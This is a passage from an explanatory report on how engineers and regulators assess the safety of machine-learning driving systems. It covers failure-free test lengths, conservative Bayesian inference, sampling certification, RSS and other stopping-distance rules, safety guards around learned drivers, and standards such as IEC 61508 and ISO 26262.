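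Such events can consist of familiar elements. Bloomfield and Rushby recount an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver struck a pedestrian, who ended up beneath a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi then dragged the person several yards. Ordinary test plans include pedestrians, cars and collisions, but probably not that sequence.

Finally, a system can change the inputs it receives. If pedestrians learn that robotaxis always stop for them, more of them may step into the road without looking, and the robotaxis will face harder situations than their tests contained. A system's own mistakes can also make its later inputs harder. A robotaxi that brakes late ends up closer to the pedestrian and has less time for its next decision. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists other reasons failures cluster, such as a sudden change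 in driving conditions or an error that corrupts the software's internal state. If failures cluster, one hour is not independent of the next, and the 3/p rule no longer holds.

Feedback also makes failures harder to count. When a safety monitor makes a car brake and nobody gets hurt, the safe outcome doesn't show that the braking was necessary. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain that engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking. The reconstruction depends on a model of how other road users behave, which may be wrong.

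### Can prior knowledge shorten the test?

The 3/p rule uses only test results. An assessor usually knows more, such as how carefully the developers worked and how similar systems performed. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a *prior distribution*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test begins. Few assessors could justify their choice of prior, and when a test contains no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on that choice.

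*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires much less of the assessor. In the version Zhao and colleagues use, the assessor states a confidence θ that the system already meets the developers' goal, a failure rate of at most g. The assessor also states the lowest physically possible failure rate, which for a car is above zero because tyres can burst even if the software is perfect. The method then considers every prior distribution consistent with these statements and gives the result for the least favourable one.

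With a failure-free test, that distribution has a simple form. It gives probability θ to a rate of exactly g, so the system meets its goal but only just. The remaining probability goes to a rate just above p, the limit that the assessor wants to rule out, because a system that barely misses the limit is the hardest to tell apart from a safe one. After n miles without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

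θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Setting this equal to 95% and solving for n gives, for small rates,

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − g)

Zhao and colleagues take p to be the fatality rate of human drivers and g to be a hundredth of it. They give results for prior confidence of 10% and 90%, and the formula supplies the value in between:

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Fatality-free miles needed to show that it is at least as safe |
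|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles therefore correspond to roughly even prior odds. A confident assessor can accept a much shorter test, while a sceptical one needs a longer test than the classical rule requires. No amount of driving will support a claim that the rate is lower than g, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below g.

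In conventional engineering, 90% confidence would come from verified designs and the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, such as one that stops the car, could justify that confidence in a self-driving car. Comparable evidence is hard to find for the learned part, so the method reduces testing most for the systems that engineers already understand best.

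Conservative inference can also support a gradual release. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that an assessor who is 95% sure a system contains no faults can, after n hours without failure, expect about 10n more. Without that prior confidence, the assessor can expect only even odds of another n hours without failure. A maker with strong prior evidence could therefore test for 10,000 hours, run a small fleet for 100,000 hours in its first year, and use that experience to justify a larger fleet in the second. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that early adopters face a higher estimated risk than later ones, but argue that the risk is low enough at every stage. Pedestrians where the first fleet runs bear the same higher risk, although they did not choose to use the system.

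Salako and Muhammad examine what happens when test records lack detail. Their example is a monitor that watches a self-driving car and decides whether to intervene. It can intervene needlessly (a false positive) or fail to intervene when it should (a false negative). A detailed log records which error occurred, while a coarse log records only that there was one. If no errors occur, both logs support the same conclusions.

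If the monitor makes its first mistake after about 900 billion correct decisions, the assessor needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence with the coarse log, and roughly 10 trillion with the detailed log. The 10 trillion figure assumes that the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of error separately. Otherwise, confidence falls to zero and no number of further correct decisions can restore it.

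Less information leads to more optimism here because the type of error matters. An assessor might reasonably suspect that good monitors of this kind almost never miss a danger and only ever brake needlessly. To that assessor, one missed danger is strong evidence that this monitor is not a good one. A calculation based on the coarse log does not distinguish the two errors, so it does not account for the possibility that a recorded failure was a missed danger. To correct this, Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every combination of errors consistent with the log and keeping the lowest confidence. Their numbers are illustrative, and they do not translate errors per decision into accidents per mile. The result still matters for regulators who rely on makers' logs, because an assessment based on a count of failures without their types can seem cautious when it is not.

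Another weakness is the assumption that test results are independent. If the assessor doubts this even slightly, the guaranteed confidence in Salako and Muhammad's calculations rises at first as failure-free results accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. A reliable system would produce a very long run without failures, but so would an unreliable one during a long spell of easy conditions. Salako and Zhao conclude that an assessor needs a certain level of confidence before testing begins, or good results will eventually count against the system.

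The method can carry some evidence across an update. Suppose version A of a car has driven the 69 million miles in the table, and the maker releases version B. If the assessor were certain that B is no worse than A, B would need no new miles. According to Zhao and colleagues, B needs another 19 million miles if the assessor is 99% certain, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% certain. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the assessor had 90% confidence that A met its goal but is only 80% certain that B is no worse. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city whose roads are probably no more dangerous.

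### Preparing for the worst conditions on a list

If the mix of conditions is unpredictable, a designer can try to make the system acceptable under each of them, so that the mix matters less. This is the purpose of the safety reserves that Varshney and Alemzadeh define, which limit how far a model can fall short of the best available model in the worst case considered. The following invented figures show how this works for two models. They give the number of pedestrians that each model overlooks per million encounters:

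| | Dry | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 50 | 900 |
| Model B | 30 | 70 | 200 |
| Best achievable model | 10 | 40 | 150 |

If the list of conditions contains only dry weather and rain, model A is at most 10 worse than the best achievable model and model B is up to 30 worse, so the designer picks A. If the list also includes snow, A is up to 750 worse and B at most 50 worse, so the designer picks B. Using ratios instead of differences leads to the same choices. Either way, the designer doesn't need to know how often it snows, which is an advantage over using an average.

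But the choice of model depends entirely on whether snow is on the list. A maker has a commercial reason to leave it off, since model A performs better on most days and in most demonstrations. That omission would put pedestrians at risk when it snows. An authority that approves the robot's *operating domain*, the conditions in which it may run, is better placed to choose. It can require the maker to include snow or forbid the robot to operate in it.

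The authority still needs the numbers in the table, and for rare conditions they may not exist. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that where training data are missing, a model's behaviour depends on assumptions built into its design. They suggest that a system should pass the decision to a person when it meets a rare combination of features. It cannot rely on its confidence score alone to recognise such cases, because the score means little where there were no data. When a decision must come within milliseconds, a person has no time to make it, so the system can only stop in some reasonable way.

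### Certifying a failure rate by sampling

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a procedure in which a public authority makes the value judgements and engineers make the measurements. The authority fixes an acceptable failure probability, δ, and an input domain, ε, which defines how far inputs may vary. For a braking system's camera, the domain might include glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. The developer must then show that the system's failure rate within this domain is at most δ.

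For the measurement they use a method called RoMA, which works without access to the inside of the model:

1. The developer takes an image that the model classifies correctly and generates many randomly altered versions of it, all within ε.
2. For each version, the developer records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer.
3. A statistical test checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they do not, a mathematical transformation may bring them closer to one.
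4. From the fitted normal distribution, the developer calculates the probability that a wrong answer's score crosses the threshold for a failure.

An extension, gRoMA, repeats this for many images from one category, such as images with pedestrians, and averages the results.

Levy and Perl compared RoMA's estimates with exact calculations on 300-neuron networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The estimates were within 1% of the true probabilities and took less than 16 minutes, whereas the exact method took hours and failed to finish within a day on slightly larger networks. This is good evidence that RoMA can estimate moderate probabilities in small networks. It is much weaker evidence that RoMA can estimate probabilities near one in a billion, the target Levy and Perl adopt in their braking example. If the 1% means one percentage point, that margin of error is ten million times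 the target.

RoMA's assumption that scores are normally distributed is a particular concern. When researchers replaced single characters in sentences to imitate typing errors, language models' scores often failed the test for normality, even after the transformation. RoMA's estimates were still close to the true values in an exhaustive check (94.44% against 94.61%, and 93.94% against 93.84%). But Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee is lost without normality. The developer must then narrow the domain until the scores are normally distributed, or check every case, which is impractical for large models.

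Even if the scores pass the test for normality, the failure rate can be far above the target. In a normal distribution, a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the mean, and a sample of a few thousand scores contains almost no information about that region. Suppose one altered image in a million has glare within a narrow range of angles that makes the model fail. A sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of including no such image, yet the true failure rate is at least a thousand times the target. Levy and Perl list such narrow regions of failure among the threats to their method.

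Averaging over many images brings in a second source of error, which gRoMA limits with *Hoeffding's inequality*. For n independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that their average misses the true mean by t or more is at most

2e^(−2nt²)

For an error of 0.001 with 95% confidence, the developer sets this expression to 0.05 and gets

n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.001²) ≈ 1.8 million

That is 1.8 million images, each with its own set of alterations, and the remaining error is still a million times as large as one in a billion. Levy and Perl suggest using the same inequality to plan a test for δ = 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence. Reducing the error to δ would take about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ images, or more than 80,000 years at a million images per second.

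Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful here because it doesn't use the fact that failures are rare. A simple failure-free test with one altered version per image would need about 4.6 billion images for the same confidence. A computer could process that many, but the developer would first have to collect them, each independently drawn and correctly labelled. Even then, the certificate would omit an important kind of failure. The sampling starts from images that the model classifies correctly, so it excludes any pedestrian whom the model overlooks in perfect conditions.

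The proposal's best feature may be its non-statistical requirement that an authority state publicly, before anyone measures anything, what failure rate it accepts and under what conditions. The braking example is a proof of concept, and Levy and Perl leave trials on a deployed system to future work.

### The case against relying on tests

All of these methods need something that tests cannot supply. Conservative inference needs justified confidence from other sources, and Salako and Muhammad caution that their results hold only between significant updates or changes of environment. A safety reserve covers only the conditions on its list, and nobody knows how the model will behave under any other conditions. A certificate like Levy and Perl's does not cover inputs outside the chosen domain, and they regard it as invalid once real conditions move materially away from that domain.

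Bloomfield and Rushby conclude from problems of this sort that testing alone is enough only for everyday risks. One reason is the length of the tests required. The other is that testing assumes the future will resemble the past, and testers can defend that assumption only by analysing the system and its surroundings. Proving a failure rate of one in a billion by testing alone would take 115,000 years of flying, so aircraft makers study the design until they have good reason to believe that it contains few or no faults, then confirm that belief with a feasible amount of testing.

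Bloomfield and Rushby think the necessary understanding of learned systems is infeasible at present, because developers produce a system's behaviour by experimenting with training examples and cannot follow its inner workings in enough detail. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but this second claim could change as the science advances. Researchers have formally verified safety properties of the small collision-avoidance networks mentioned above. According to Levy and Perl, however, such proofs become intractable beyond a few thousand neurons, so they offer little help with the models that drive cars.

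Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend trusting the learned component as little as possible and surrounding it with *guards*, simpler systems that check its behaviour and step in when it goes wrong. If engineers can verify the guard by conventional means, the safety of the whole system no longer depends on knowing how often the learned component fails. But they acknowledge that a guard on a vehicle must also perceive the world. A guard that keeps a robot two metres away from pedestrians has to detect the pedestrians first, and will probably need machine learning to do so.

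## How do stopping-distance rules work when a learned system does the seeing?

The simplest guard for a moving machine is a *stopping-distance rule*, which requires that it always be able to stop within the space judged to be clear. Most of the rule is elementary physics, but in a self-driving car that judgment usually comes from a learned system.

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car travelling at speed v. During the response time t, while the system detects the pedestrian and applies the brakes, the car covers a distance of v·t. It then slows at a constant rate a. Coming to rest takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The stopping distance is therefore

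d = v·t + v²/(2a)

A car moving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) with a response time of one second travels 15 metres before it starts to brake. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it travels another 18.75 metres, so it needs 33.8 metres to stop. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 43.1 metres. A class-level rule that covers both cars has to be based on the weaker brakes, so the better car must keep over nine metres more distance than it needs.

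The next table shows what happens if a standard sets 33.8 metres anyway and something turns out worse than planned.

| | Distance needed | Speed on reaching a pedestrian 33.8 m away |
|---|---|---|
| As planned | 33.8 m | 0 |
| Brakes of 4 m/s² instead of 6 | 43.1 m | 8.7 m/s |
| Detection half a second late | 41.3 m | 9.5 m/s |
| No detection | no distance is enough | 15 m/s |

Half a second of delay uses up only 7.5 metres, but the car still hits the pedestrian at almost two-thirds of its original speed, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. A longer margin can make up for weak brakes or slow detection, but it doesn't help a pedestrian whom the system never detects, however far away that person is.

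### Following a moving car

A car rarely needs to keep its full stopping distance from the vehicle in front, because that vehicle also takes time to stop. Keeping that distance would also leave gaps that other drivers would fill. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) worked out how much distance a car does need. Their model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), is a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. They developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

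In the worst case that RSS allows for, the front car suddenly brakes hard, the rear car speeds up until it responds, and it then brakes only gently. The rear car avoids a collision if the gap is at least

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_accel)² / (2·a_min) − v_f² / (2·a_max)

or zero, if the result is negative. The symbols have these meanings:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars;
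- ρ is the rear car's response time;
- a_accel is the most that the rear car may accelerate during the response time;
- a_min is the least that the rear car will brake afterwards;
- a_max is the hardest that the front car may brake.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third gives its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last gives the front car's braking distance.

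For two cars travelling at 15 m/s, with a response time of one second, a_accel of 2 m/s², a_min of 4 m/s² and a_max of 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 15 + 1 + 36.1 − 14.1, or about 38 metres. The rear car covers that distance in 2.5 seconds, so the three-second rule for human drivers is slightly stricter than the formula. At 30 m/s the formula gives 103 metres, or 3.4 seconds, and the three-second rule is too lax, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

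Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which responds in this way whenever the gap becomes too short will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than a_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in formal verification, restates the result as a theorem about a more detailed model. Both proofs assume that the car knows the true speeds and distances. If the front car is travelling at 10 m/s but the rear car's sensors measure 15 m/s, the rear car keeps a gap of 38 metres when it needs 46.

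The gap also depends on a_max, the hardest braking the rule assumes of the front car. With no upper limit, the rear car must treat the front car as stationary, and the gap in the example rises from 38 metres to 52. A low value keeps traffic flowing, but the rule fails whenever the driver in front brakes harder than expected. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should choose these parameters, with different values for wet or icy roads and, if necessary, for robotic and human drivers. The regulator would then fix the formula and its constants, and the cars' speeds would determine the distance, which would make RSS a class-level margin.

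RSS is designed to ensure that a car never *causes* an accident, which is a weaker goal than never being in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car hemmed in on a motorway cannot stop surrounding cars from swerving into it. The weaker goal is a sensible limit on what to ask of a driver, but a car that meets it can still run over a pedestrian.

### What may a car assume about other people?

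A developer using such a formula needs limits on how hard other drivers brake and how fast pedestrians walk. IEEE 2846, which the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, lists the minimum set of assumptions that a developer must consider. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) explains the procedure. The developer describes a scenario, works out which movements could bring another road user closer to the car, and sets a limit on each. For a car driving behind another vehicle, the only such movement is the lead vehicle's braking, which RSS calls a_max. For a pedestrian who crosses where there is no crosswalk, there are nine limits, covering speed, acceleration, braking and changes of direction.

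The limits have to cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", meaning technically possible and happening at a credible or measurable rate. IEEE has issued further guidance on finding the numbers. Certad and colleagues took their limits from almost three hours of drone footage of a university campus in Aachen, which showed 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. For each scenario and type of road user, they used the most extreme value in the footage.

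The results include 4,416 cases of a pedestrian moving alongside a car, in which the highest sideways speed was 0.22 m/s. In the 73 cases of a cyclist doing so, it was zero. A developer who used that figure as a limit would be assuming that cyclists never swerve. But at 95% confidence, 73 cases without a swerve are compatible with up to 4% of cyclists swerving. A limit based on the highest value in a small sample needs an added margin, because that value is nearly always lower than the highest value on the road.

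The limits in IEEE 2846 describe only other people's behaviour, however accurate they are. The IEEE working group states that the standard does not cover perception and prediction errors or guarantee the safety of the overall system. A car can therefore satisfy every assumption in the standard and still hit a cyclist it never detected.

### Distances for factory robots and motorways

Machine builders have used a similar formula for much longer. ISO 13855, a standard on where to place protective devices around machinery, sets the minimum distance between a danger zone and the device that detects people approaching it as

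S = K·T + C

Here K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the total time the device and machine take to respond and stop, and C is an allowance for how far someone can reach past the device before it reacts. For a person on foot, K is 1.6 m/s. If T is half a second and C is 0.85 metres, about the reach of an arm, the distance is 0.8 + 0.85 = 1.65 metres. ISO 10218-2, the standard for installing industrial robots, applies the same reasoning to robots that share a space with people. Because the robot also moves, the distance includes how far it travels before it stops, plus allowances for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

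Those last allowances have no counterpart in the basic RSS formula. They work in a factory because the sensor's task is simple. A light curtain stops the machine when anything interrupts its beams, so it doesn't have to distinguish a person from a shadow. The approach speed is still an assumption about the class of people who work there, and someone who runs at the machine will exceed it.

Road vehicles have at least one fixed table of this kind. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its motorway lane without the driver's constant attention. For speeds up to 60 km/h, it sets following distances that rise from a time gap of 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, at 60 km/h. By the stopping-distance formula, 26.7 metres is enough for a car that brakes at 6 m/s² to avoid hitting one ahead that brakes at 8 m/s², if it responds within 1.25 seconds.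 The table sets the same distance for a car that brakes at only 4 m/s², which would have to respond in less than 0.6 seconds.

### Does the UN's new regulation set distances?

The UN has since taken a different approach to fully automated driving. In June 2026 its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for such systems. The forum voted on two versions with the same content because countries belong to different treaties. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, participating members of a 1958 agreement approved one version unanimously, and 13 countries, including the United States, China and Canada, approved the other under a 1998 agreement. Only the 1958 agreement lets a manufacturer whose car is approved in one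 member country sell it in the others without further checks.

Accounts differ on when the rules take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), published the day after the vote, gives a date roughly one month later, while the secretary of the responsible working party told AFP that he expected January 2027. January is more plausible for the version under the 1958 treaty, which gives its members six months to object after the UN notifies them. As of October 2026, the forum has adopted the regulation, but it is probably not yet in force.

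Official accounts describe a regulation based on a safety case, like the UL 4600 standard. In a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the maker's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), also found no single performance threshold in the draft. Makers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and, according to WAM, drive at least as well as a competent human.

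An annex to the draft regulation lists some of what a system must take into account, such as the behaviour of pedestrians, cyclists and animals, much as IEEE 2846 does for road users. At a meeting in May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user", and some other experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The group postponed the decision. It was also preparing a guidance document on interpreting the rules, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists for a session in September 2026.

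Unlike Regulation 157's table, a safety case can allow a following distance that suits a particular car's brakes and sensors. But the maker then proposes the distance, and the authority has to judge the argument for it. That argument will depend on how often the car's perception fails, which is the problem discussed in the previous section.

### How much does a stopping distance vary?

If perception works perfectly, engineers can calculate how large a margin ordinary variation requires. Karjol and Alawneh (2026), in *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty*, simulated a car that brakes automatically for a stationary vehicle. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) will be compulsory on new light vehicles in the United States from September 2029. Their method, *Monte Carlo simulation*, repeats a calculation thousands of times with randomly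 drawn inputs. They varied five of these:

- initial speed, with a mean of 30 m/s and a standard deviation of 2;
- friction between tyre and road, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1;
- the slope of the road, level on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees;
- the car's mass;
- air resistance.

In 12,000 runs, the mean stopping distance was 79.2 metres, with a standard deviation of 12.2 metres. The simple formula gives almost the same mean, with 75 metres for braking from 30 m/s at 6 m/s² and about 4.5 metres for the delay while brake pressure builds up.

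| Distance when braking begins | Probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 79.2 m | about 47% |
| 100.6 m | 5% |
| 111.1 m | 1% |
| 122.7 m | 0.1% |

A system that brakes at the average stopping distance therefore fails almost half the time. Reducing the risk to 1% takes another 31.9 metres, a safety factor of 1.4 over the mean. A normal distribution would put the 1% point at about 108 metres, which is too low because stopping distances are slightly more spread out on the long side. The last row is based on only about 12 of the 12,000 runs, so it is much less certain than the others.

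The results depend heavily on the chosen inputs. The simulated car never brakes harder than 6 m/s², and friction limits its braking only when the friction coefficient falls below about 0.61, which happens in roughly 3% of runs. The study therefore mostly describes dry roads. With a coefficient of 0.4, as on a slippery wet road, the simple formula gives a stopping distance of about 119 metres, so even an average car would need more than the 111.1 metres meant to keep the risk to 1%. A class-level rule would need either separate distances for wet and dry roads or one distance long enough for both.

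Karjol and Alawneh acknowledge that their simulation starts when the brakes activate, so it leaves out missed or late detections, hidden obstacles and vehicles that cut in. It also leaves out the loss of braking power as brakes heat up. At 30 m/s, detecting an obstacle one second late would use up 30 metres of the 31.9-metre reserve. They also propose running the simulation on board the car to decide when to brake. On the faster of two computers designed for vehicles, perception, decision and simulation together took about 0.69 seconds. At 30 m/s, the car would travel about 21 metres while waiting for the result, unless it had started calculating before it needed one.

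A longer stopping distance cannot remove the risk from vehicles the system never detects. Suppose the system fails to detect one stationary vehicle in 1,000 at any range and otherwise performs as in the simulation. The total risk is about 1.1% at 111.1 metres and about 0.2% at 122.7 metres, and it remains at least 0.1% at any greater distance. To reduce that minimum, engineers have to improve detection, and to know what it is, they have to measure how often detection fails.

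### A simple rule around a learned driver

Some engineers now use stopping distances in the kind of guard that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, built such a guard for TransFuser v6, a network that drives using data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The guard leaves the network unchanged and works in three steps:

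1. It reads the objects, radar echoes and planned path that the network makes available along with each command.
2. It applies five rules, which turn this information into limits on throttle, brakes and steering. They cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at high speed.
3. If the command breaks a limit, the guard replaces it with the nearest command that breaks none.

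The rule for obstacles uses a version of the RSS distance. Other rules use the braking formula to find the highest speed from which the car can stop within d metres. Ignoring response time, that speed is √(2ad), where a is the braking deceleration. With brakes of 6 m/s² and 12 metres to a red light, it is 12 m/s. If the car is travelling at 15 m/s, the guard makes it brake regardless of the network's command.

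Patiño Idarraga and colleagues directly tested the effect of distribution shift by running the guard in a driving simulator on 100 pairs of short routes, each with a rare hazard. Both routes in a pair pose the same problem on the same road, but only one uses objects like those in the network's training data.

| | Network alone | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar routes completed cleanly | 93.3% | 92.3% |
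| Unfamiliar routes completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes with a collision with fixed scenery | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes on which the car drove too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard helped most where the network had the least experience, which is what a regulator would want from a reserve against unknown failures. It worked mainly by slowing the car down, and more routes timed out. On a second set of tests, with scenarios the network knew well, clean completions fell from 99.0% to 94.8%.

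The improvement in pedestrian safety is promising, but it rests on few collisions. Over three runs of 100 routes, 6.3% and 3.0% correspond to about 19 and 9 collisions. The figures for the network alone come from a public leaderboard, whereas Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded version themselves, so differences between the two set-ups may account for part of the gap. The guarded car still hit a pedestrian on 3% of routes, which is far above any target failure rate a road authority would accept, even for routes chosen for their hazards.

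Patiño Idarraga and colleagues call the guard's corrections safe by construction, provided that perception reports the hazard correctly. That condition is demanding because much of the guard's information comes from the network it is meant to check. Radar is the main exception. In one test, the network misidentified a painted wall as open road and accelerated towards it. The guard braked because the radar detected something solid, which the guard did not need to identify. In another test, the network planned a path into the oncoming lane. The guard cannot plan a better route, so it could only stop the car. The simulator recorded the stop as a timeout, but in real traffic its safety would depend on where the car came to rest.

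### Can anything make up for a missed pedestrian?

A stopping-distance rule limits the harm a car's motion can do only while the car's picture of its surroundings is correct. Engineers have three main responses to this problem, and each solves part of it.

One approach is to use independent sensors. Mobileye splits its perception system into two subsystems, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Assuming the two fail independently, the company multiplies their probabilities of missing an object, so it can test each against a much less demanding target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to support a rate of one death in a billion hours.

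Multiplying the two subsystems' miss rates gives the wrong answer if they tend to fail together, as with Butler and Finelli's separately written programs, and weather alone can make them do so. Suppose each subsystem misses one pedestrian in 10,000 in clear weather and one in 100 in fog, and that 1% of encounters happen in fog. Each then misses about two in 10,000 overall, and multiplying those averages gives one joint miss in 25 million encounters. The true rate is about one in a million, because nearly all the joint misses happen in fog. The subsystems fail independently within each kind of weather, so engineers could examine them in clear conditions and find nothing wrong. Different sensors are still worth having, as the painted wall shows, but a regulator should not accept the product of two averages as evidence.

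A car can also limit its speed to what it can see. Solving the stopping-distance formula for speed gives

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

If parked cars hide everything beyond five metres, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² and responds in half a second may drive at most 5.3 m/s, or 19 km/h. This limit protects people whom no sensor could have detected in time. One of RSS's five rules is "be careful of areas with limited visibility".

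Mobileye objects to taking this to its limit. On a residential street lined with parked cars, a child on a fast electric bike might shoot out at any point, and a car driving slowly enough to be ready for that everywhere would block traffic. No human drives that slowly, so society evidently accepts some risk, and Mobileye wants regulators to define how much. The company has a commercial interest in cars that keep moving, but the trade-off is real. A more basic weakness is that the method works only where the system can tell that its view is blocked. If the network fails to recognise a pedestrian in plain sight, the system treats the space they occupy as clear. A car could instead treat space as occupied until a sensor has measured it to be empty, but it would then also stop for steam and drifting plastic bags.

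The remaining reply is to widen the margin when confidence falls. Saad Saoud and Ayyash (2026), in *Integrity-Gated Eco-CACC*, designed a system for a car that approaches traffic lights in a way that saves energy. It compares the car's own estimate of its position with satellite and lidar data, checks for conflicts with the traffic signals and other vehicles, and combines the results in a trust score τ between 0 and 1. The car then needs its normal stopping distance plus an allowance, in metres, of

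15 × ln(1/τ)

The allowance is 1.6 metres at a score of 0.9 and 12 metres at 0.45. Below 0.45 the system stops saving energy and brakes at 2.5 m/s².

In simulations, the car stopped 15 metres before the line when the signal timing differed from the prediction, and 33 metres before it when a vehicle ahead braked. When satellite positioning failed, the score stayed high enough for the car to continue through the junction. These demonstrations of the principle are encouraging, but each scenario was constructed and had no real sensor noise.

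The method's proof assumes that the measured disagreement between sensors is at least as large as the true error. This holds if one sensor drifts and the others do not, but not if they all make the same mistake. If every sensor misses the same pedestrian, they agree perfectly and the score stays high. A network's own confidence is no better a guide because, as Varshney and Alemzadeh warned, it means little in situations unlike the training data. The margin grows when the system detects a problem, so it does not account for undetected errors, which are the most dangerous.

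A speed limit is the only one of these protections that still works when detection fails completely, because it caps the speed at which the car or robot can hit someone. Paez-Granados and Billard found no significant risk of serious chest injury from impacts by their mobility device at 1.5 m/s, and a limit like that relies on a working speedometer rather than a neural network. Such a low limit would be practical for pavement robots but not for cars on a main road, so pedestrians there depend on the failure rate of the perception system, however long a stopping distance the rule requires.

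## What do existing standards require of each risk class?

Standards for machinery, cars and aircraft sort equipment into classes by the harm it could do. Depending on the standard, a class may carry a maximum failure rate, a required development procedure, or a duty to assess the product. Few of these requirements are safety margins. The maker chooses the margin needed to meet a maximum failure rate, and a development procedure may involve no margin.

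### Maximum failure rates

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and the railway, machinery and process industries have based their own standards on it. It has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), each with a band of permitted failure rates:

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
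| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

The rates per demand apply to functions needed at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and the hourly rates apply to functions needed more often or all the time.

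Engineers find the required safety integrity level (SIL) by comparing the risk without protection to the risk they will accept. Suppose the pressure in a boiler rises dangerously once every five years, and the operator accepts at most one explosion in 2,500 years. The shutdown system may then fail in at most one of every 500 demands, which is SIL 2. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) associates SIL 1 and 2 with the chemical industry, SIL 3 with railway stations and SIL 4 with nuclear power plants.

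Aviation regulators start from the effect of a failure on the flight. For airliners they use these categories:

| Category | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million | B |
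| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from the accident record. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore allowed all the systems together one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and allowed each an equal share, or one per billion hours.

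Airliners must also have an actual safety margin. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, so an aircraft in normal condition is always at least two failures away from one. For example, a manufacturer cannot leave out the second hydraulic system by showing that the first almost never fails.

### How a car's hazards get a level

ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, uses three scores for each hazard:

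- *severity*, from S1 for light or moderate injuries to S3 for injuries that are likely to be fatal;
- *exposure*, from E1 for very rare driving situations to E4 for those that make up more than 10% of driving time;
- *controllability*, from C1 if nearly everyone involved could avoid the harm to C3 if fewer than 90% could.

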